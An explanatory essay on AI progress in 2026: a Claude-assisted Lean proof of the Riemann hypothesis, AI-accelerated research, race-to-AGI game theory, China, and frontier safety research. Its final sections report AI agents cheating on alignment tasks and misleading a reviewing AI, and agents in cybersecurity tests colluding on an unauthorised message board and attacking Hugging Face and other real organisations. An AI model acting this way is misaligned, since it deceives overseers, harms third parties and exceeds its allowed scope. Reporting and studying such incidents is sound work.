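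On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, and Alpöge acknowledged that people could be cynical about the timing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, more than any person could read. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step.

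A proof like this could be wrong in several ways even if the computer accepts it. The code might prove something subtly different from the Riemann hypothesis, include an extra assumption, or exploit a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed these possibilities the next day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, so a single bug is unlikely to explain the result. Two of these checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof.

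Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had been running his own checks since the announcement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and that the main results rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, which would be a slight concern if his were the only checks, but dozens of other people compiled the code themselves and got the same proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* called this as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now.

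The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, and its president said they were written in "a pre-AI era". The delay is about who deserves the prize and whether people can understand the proof, so it gives little reason to doubt the result. OpenAI's September claim to have solved another of the institute's problems, on the flow of fluids, is less certain because mathematicians haven't fully vetted that proof, though they think it looks right.

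Levent Alpöge steered Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's own command of the subject. Even so, Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human was about to find this proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

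Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and he thinks that includes making better AI. This is plausible for part of the work. A developer can test whether a new training method raises a model's score, and an AI could try thousands of such methods. But each large experiment ties up chips for days or weeks, while Lean can check a step of a proof almost at once. A higher score can also mean the model has improved only at the test.

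### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. At about the same time, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

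Anthropic has committed to serious security and monitoring measures by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. It invited METR to check whether it had reached that point. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, after an eleven-week investigation, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

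Most of the measurable evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this. The acceleration is hard to see in the models Anthropic has released and becomes clear only when one adds three stronger models it had kept internal, which is a good reason not to judge the pace of research by public products alone.

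Epoch follows the best score from any company, which helps explain why its line stayed fairly straight while Anthropic's got steeper. One company can speed up for a while without moving Epoch's line much, especially if its best models are secret. But if research has really become twice as fast across the industry, Epoch's line should eventually bend upwards too.

METR's estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's own claims, but outsiders can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

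Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line is a close call. If research is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, research would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution, so AI brings Anthropic just short of two years of progress in one. But the baseline is 2025, when AI was already helping a little, and a baseline with no AI would give a higher figure. Based on the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the line.

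Staff give much larger numbers, with Anthropic employees who used its best internal model telling METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That could be true of some of their work without making research 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only twice as fast. People are also bad at estimating this. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and how it framed questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get realistic answers.

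OpenAI asked a better question when it surveyed 101 of its research staff about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team would be equally happy to lose 40% of its people or all its agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If they made everyone 12 times as productive, the team should be willing to give up eleven out of twelve people to keep them.

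OpenAI's agents improved quickly between March and October 2026, but from a low base. Their estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. They did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks data like these refute the famous charts. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. He found that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon on its own research grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, would predict. A rough calculation supports him, but also suggests that the choice of 80% matters a great deal. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's figures, and treating each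 group of tasks as if all of them had its middle length, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at a 50% success rate doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend, while the horizon at 80% hardly changes. The agents improved most on long tasks they used to fail, without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Two data points are too few to trust the details, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of OpenAI's data. But the 50% horizon matters more to someone who wants an agent to attempt many ideas, and the 80% horizon to someone who has to rely on it unsupervised.

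The horizons differ as strikingly in level as in growth. Recent models have a horizon of about a week on METR's tasks, while OpenAI's agents have one of a couple of hours on the company's own work. METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. OpenAI also cautions that staff may have changed what they ask of agents as the models improved. If they now assign harder tasks, OpenAI's figures understate the progress. That would weaken Naam's argument about growth, but not his point that a week-long horizon on METR's chart doesn't mean a week-long horizon in office work.

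Mowshowitz compares METR's findings at Anthropic with the same *AI 2027* scenario and concludes that actual progress is several months ahead of it. By his simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

People may be the bottleneck in AI research. OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and they still thought they were better than the AI at choosing what to investigate. One of them wasn't at all sure this would last. If people still have to do, say, a fifth of the work at their usual speed, research can never go more than five times as fast, however good the AI is at everything else. Five times would still be alarming, but full recursive self-improvement requires AI to do that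 last fifth too, and METR's tests of judgment suggest that it can't yet.

### More code, but not much more software

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that this doesn't establish that science is going any faster. Work that an agent reports as finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to fix.

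The same thing happens in the wider software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If activity rose by the full 180%, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of that extra code may have improved the software, but then users would have had a reason to download more of it. More likely, writing code was never the slowest part. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it, and find people who want it. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a normal technology.

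Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

Customers are nevertheless spending much more on AI each year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. He argues that if AI's value to customers differs from its price, the value is probably higher, because competition from free models keeps prices down.

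Part of the acceleration in those figures may come from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5 times a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore thinks the crucial question is whether Anthropic can keep growing at close to its old rate now that it makes up so much of the total. Its 47% growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, if sustained, would amount to less than fivefold growth over a year.

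## Whether talk of a race makes companies cut safety

Many people who promise superintelligence also talk about who must build it first. Critics think this talk makes AI more dangerous, because people who believe they are in a race take less care. They are claiming both that talk of a race makes companies and governments race, or race harder, and that racing makes their AI less safe. Either claim could be true without the other. Companies might race for customers whatever anyone says about superintelligence, and a race would do little harm if the most careful developers were also the fastest.

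There is a precise model of how racing affects safety, and much looser evidence about the effects of talk.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rational teams would act if each wanted to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

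Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe, successful AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by choosing a level below $s - \Delta$, so the most it can expect from winning is about $s - \Delta$. If it accepts defeat, it can expect $s(1-e)$, because the leader's AI works with probability $s$. The follower accepts defeat as long as $s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta$. The safest choice that still lets the leader win is therefore

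$$s = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

With a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The technology is equally dangerous in all three rows. The risk rises only because the teams mind more about losing.

A lead of 1 equals the head start toward superintelligence that a team would gain by abandoning every precaution. If, for illustration, that head start were two years, a six-month lead would be 0.25, and at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster would be 75%. A three-month lead at an enmity of 0.5 would give the same risk. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Amodei estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 12 months behind. So even a fairly friendly race between American companies could be as dangerous as a bitter one between American and Chinese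 companies.

### How talk raises the stakes

Anyone who describes a rival's victory as a catastrophe is arguing for a high enmity, $e$. Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials in an AI race could come to think like the Americans who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. Such officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. The 2013 model leaves out people with an enmity above 1, who would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

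It also matters whose enmity rises. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but the leader's own enmity plays no part in the derivation above. The leader cuts safety only to stop the follower from overtaking, so what counts is how much the follower dreads the leader's success. If the United States leads China, the safety of American AI depends on what Chinese leaders expect from an American victory. An American official who promises "global dominance" may therefore do more harm than one who warns about Chinese AI. (When neither side knows who is ahead, both sides' enmity matters.)

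Distrust has the same effect as enmity. Suppose the follower doesn't mind who succeeds, but thinks the leader's AI is only half as likely to work safely as the leader claims. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.4, as it would at an enmity of 0.5. A company that trusts only itself with superintelligence is in this position, and can make the race more dangerous even if it wishes its rivals well.

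The formula also gives some support to people who want a bigger lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" over China would let the United States use some of it for safety work. In the model, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, until safety is complete. But the steps a country takes to extend its lead can also raise enmity. If American restrictions on chips increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Supporters of the restrictions have to show that the restrictions increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

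More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
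| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows a rival is right behind it has to cut safety to stay in front. If it doesn't know where it stands in the race, it has less reason to gamble, because it may already be comfortably ahead. AI companies publish test scores with almost every new model, so they are close to the situation in which every team knows its rivals' progress. They could hide their progress, but according to the paper, secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach an agreement.

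Adding teams also usually raises the risk. If all the teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, a third team raises the risk from 67% to 75%. A new company adds this risk by making everyone hurry more, even if it is as careful as the others.

### What the model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model in which every precaution slows a team down, the race has one winner, and teams choose their level of safety once and never negotiate.

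The first assumption is often false. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, pointed out that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful at all. But like other pressure from customers, this does little to prevent rare catastrophes.

Another reader suggested adding a government regulator. Suppose the law forbids any safety level below 0.5. If the leader has a lead of 0.2, it can then choose 0.7 and still win even if the follower drops to the legal minimum. So the leader can choose 0.7 even at an enmity of 1, when it would have chosen 0.2 without the law. This works only if the law binds both of them, which is a problem if they are in different countries.

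The assumption that the race will have a single winner may matter most. An article in Lawfare argues that competition in AI has no finish line, and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors because knowledge leaks so quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. It might need to be fifteen steps ahead rather than one, and a rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centres before it got that far. If whoever comes second catches up after a year, losing isn't a catastrophe, and there is much less reason to take risks to avoid it. However, if AI could improve itself very fast, a small lead could become a huge one, so people who expect this have more reason to fear losing.

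The model also understates the harm in some ways. Racing can make AI less safe even if no company cuts its precautions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if developers replace their AI models twice as often, safety researchers have half as long to study each one. Faster AI could speed up safety research too, but a racing company has strong reasons to use that help on its next model instead. Testing also loses much of its value in a race, because finding that a model is too dangerous to release helps only if the company is willing to hold it back.

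The model gives good reason to think that a smaller lead, more rivals or more fear of losing will reduce safety, but it can't show how large the effect is at real companies.

### What competition did to the companies' promises

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers just days to check its latest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

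Both explanations could be true. A computer can run thousands of known tests overnight, but people need time to think of new ones. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A team with a few days would have missed them. The evidence that competition shortened the tests is good but not conclusive, since it comes from anonymous insiders and OpenAI gave a different reason.

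A few days later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. OpenAI said this last condition was meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

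The clause makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for making a weapon, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give the same instructions. The clause makes much less sense for a system that might escape its developers' control, because two such systems are more dangerous than one. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from using the clause in that case, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

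In this case, the link to competition is written into the rule. But the clause only permits weaker safeguards in certain circumstances, so adopting it didn't make any model less safe. Its main harm may be giving rivals less reason to believe OpenAI would stay careful in a close race.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its models became more capable than it could make safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

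The new rule closely resembles the formula in the 2013 model, in which a leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. Tying precautions to a lead is a problem because a company is least likely to have a large lead in a close race, which is when the model gives the highest risk of disaster. If every company reasoned as Anthropic did, all of them might continue even though each would prefer that everybody stopped.

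This is the clearest case of competition weakening a commitment, because Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason. It may also have had motives it didn't mention, since dropping a promise to pause is convenient for a company that wants to grow. But the promise was about future conduct, and nobody has shown that Anthropic trained a model in the following months that the old policy would have stopped. It has since delayed a model despite the competition.

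OpenAI gave up another promise for less clear reasons. In 2023 it said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that, according to Fortune, the team never received its share. Competition is a plausible but unconfirmed cause, since the company's commercial products needed the same scarce chips.

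In all of these cases, the evidence is about competition, not talk of a race. Companies rush products to market for ordinary commercial reasons, and OpenAI would probably have wanted to beat Google to the next release even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. To show that talk did some of the damage, someone would have to compare companies that were under similar commercial pressure but differed in whether they believed they were in a race for the future. Nobody seems to have done this. Newport's claim that belief in such a race explains OpenAI's recklessness before the Hugging Face attack is plausible, but he infers it from reports of what people at the company believe.

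### What race talk has done in Washington

Researchers worried about talk of an AI race years before ChatGPT. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one, and suggested looking for descriptions that would encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the story of an AI arms race was itself creating significant new risks.

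The best-documented effect of race talk has been on lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

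Companies and investors have since cited competition with China to oppose AI safety laws. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website to warn Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." In 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

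The lobbyists clearly thought that talk of a race would help them, but it is harder to tell whether it changed the outcome. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, his main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses, so he might have vetoed it even if nobody had mentioned China.

People also use the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic and Nvidia both say the United States must win, but Anthropic concludes that the country should keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia concludes that it should sell its technology to the whole world. Some of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon and define winning as most countries running on American chips and software. Since the same story supports both selling chips and banning their sale, it probably isn't what persuaded each company of its policy. It may still make any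 policy of slowing down harder to defend.

Executives who use China mainly as a sales pitch may not believe in the race themselves. If they don't, the race doesn't explain how carefully they test their models. Their talk could still reduce safety by preventing a law that would have made every company more careful.

### Whether racing makes a rival race

Talk of a race could also do harm by convincing another country that it has to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a table of payoffs for a choice between racing and holding back. The first number in each cell is the payoff to one country as supporters of racing see it. Where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own figure differs, it appears second.

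| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper lowers the payoff when both race, citing the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, citing doubts that AGI would bring domination.

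They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with the revised numbers, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. So a country that thinks there is any chance its rival will race should race too, if its own choice has no effect on the rival.

The authors' answer is that it does have an effect, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. Let $q_r$ be the chance that the rival races if this country does, and $q_h$ the chance if it holds back. Racing is then worth $3 - 2q_r$ and holding back is worth $3 - 3q_h$, so holding back is better when

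$$q_h < \tfrac{2}{3}\,q_r.$$

Restraint is the better choice if it cuts the chance of the rival racing by more than a third. Even with the original payoffs, it would be better if racing made the rival certain to race and restraint brought that chance below one in three. The payoffs are meant only to show an order of preference, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the argument depends much more on how countries influence each other than on how bad a race would be. Promises, inspections and the threat of sanctions would all strengthen the case for restraint by lowering $q_h$.

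There is some evidence of this influence. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant told a meeting that this opening made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails, according to Transformer. That is one person's account, but it describes the effect that critics fear.

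There is better evidence about the effects of actions than about the effects of talk. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls on technology lead China to retaliate, and the retaliation leads to tougher controls. Such controls would probably provoke China even if American officials never used the word "race".

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's warnings to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians and military officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was actually well ahead, but it went on to deploy about a thousand new long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own.

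### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Most of the research that doubts there is an AI race with China comes from a few people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge wrote the 2018 paper with Cave and a widely cited 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote their own paper and helped to write Rendall's, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. The agreement among these publications is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, but much of what they cite is public, so readers can check it.

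Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from people connected to the United States. He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent.

China's official plans mostly fit this view. The AI+ Initiative, its main national AI strategy, focuses on getting factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The 2017 plan that first alarmed Washington set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of China's AI industry in 2030. That is only about a fifth more than a recent market forecast for China and less than the forecast for the United States, according to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.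 A government that expected to dominate the world through superintelligence would presumably have set a higher target.

China's actions also suggest that it is not racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state AGI project would require. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd in a race for military supremacy. They also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

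Some evidence suggests that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In March 2026, China promised in its new five-year plan to explore ways of developing general AI. The wording is cautious but goes further than the AI+ Initiative. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. They limit their claim to what China says and does in public. A secret project would leave little public evidence, although the enormous data centres it needed would be hard to hide.

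Scarcity may also explain some of China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China might race once it had the chips. Public documents aren't enough to settle the important question of whether Chinese leaders don't want superintelligence or just lack the resources to pursue it yet.

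The comparison with the United States is also slightly unfair because Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is mostly about the Chinese government's plans, whereas the American push for superintelligence comes from private companies. The US government had no AGI project of its own either, and it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China. Neither country was racing if only official projects count, but both were if their companies' ambitions count, though the American companies had far more money to pursue them.

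On balance, the evidence suggests that several Chinese companies want to build AGI but that the Chinese state hasn't made it a national priority. This is good news for cooperation, but it weakens the case against race talk. American executives and officials have been talking about a race since 2017. If China still hasn't joined one, the talk can't have been very provocative so far. Critics could reply that such talk provokes a government only once it believes superintelligence is possible. Chinese leaders who come to believe that will also have read years of American promises to use AI for dominance.

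### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap are usually in months. Epoch AI calculated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This roughly agrees with Amodei's 6 to 12 months.

Such estimates compare models that companies have released. American companies may have much stronger ones that they use only internally, as Anthropic did in 2026, so the real gap could be wider. But Chinese developers can narrow it without matching American research, by training their models on the answers of American models (distillation) or by stealing a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies could currently stop a determined government from stealing one.

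A gap that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month gap equals about 8 points. If AI doubled the pace of research in both countries, the same seven months would equal about 16 points.

China may also be ahead in a different competition. It installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots and leads in models that anyone can download, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *China won't win the AI race* thought the global balance of power might ultimately depend on a lead in automating industry, though such a lead would be less decisive than people imagine superintelligence to be. A country that believed this would have less reason to take risks to reach superintelligence first.

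Signs that China had decided otherwise would include its government gathering the country's best chips into one project, stopping companies from publishing their strongest models, and preventing leading researchers from moving abroad.

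## Whether building the most advanced AI has made it safer

American companies could justify some of the danger of racing if building strong models taught them how to make AI safe. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that it does, and that rivals copy the good practices they develop. The evidence available by late 2026 included useful research and several accidents in which the companies' own AI agents attacked real organisations.

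### Research that needed a strong model

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of whether AI could take over some of the work of safety researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten common ways that models misbehave, including deceiving people, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, seeking power, and "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

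For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way to train the misbehaviour out of a small model, and trained that model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, rejecting any method that clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents shared their findings before trying again. They couldn't see the test questions, and another AI checked their code to stop them from copying a stronger model's answers.

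A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's result from 60% to 90% would close three quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. For every failure, their best method also improved the model's result on a test the agents hadn't been told about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

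Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents.

However, the humans got one attempt each and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The paper therefore doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, and it warns that picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be around 8 points too high.

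Anthropic's most striking figures need similar care. On deception, Claude's best method closed 85% of the gap, while the average human proposal closed 20%. Anthropic says Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller difference.

The difference in cost may matter more than who won. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the humans $150 an hour. For about $960, not counting the chips used to train models, a safety team can run five agents for two days and get 150 tested ideas. Eight hours of one person's work costs $1,200 and yields one untested idea.

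The agents in this study had to be good at research, so somebody had to build a strong model first. But the agents repaired small models that anybody can download, and those models already deceived people and sought power often enough to study. A university could have done most of this work by paying to use Claude, and Anthropic has published the code so that others can. The study supports the claim that strong models help safety research more than it supports the claim that safety researchers have to work for the companies that build them.

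One part did need an insider, because Anthropic gave its agents an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. The agents, which ran on the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5, closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each model can help align its successor. But the agents were improving the same kind of audit that produced the score, and it covered only the ten failures.

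All of these failures have tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that has no tests, such as judging whether a new model is safe overall. If AI systems do this work honestly but make mistakes that neither they nor people can detect, developers would be confident in a misaligned model, which is worse than knowing they had failed. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research without tests. They add that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only when an agent works for days, and a researcher can run far fewer experiments of that length.

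The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning, but it warned that future models might not.

### The accidents of 2026

Within nine days in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each discovered that AI agents had targeted real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests.

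| Who ran the test | When | Scale | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7–13 July | About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board; about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face | Agents controlled parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data; they also broke into OpenAI's research systems |
| Anthropic | From April | 6 of 141,006 test runs | Agents breached three organisations and reached several hundred rows of one company's data; malicious software ran on 15 systems |
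| AISI | 25–28 July | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs | AISI found no real-world harm |

The counts for the Hugging Face attack come from people outside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. They say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the report. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents were mostly helping each other cheat on a hacking test, and the attack was an offshoot of that.

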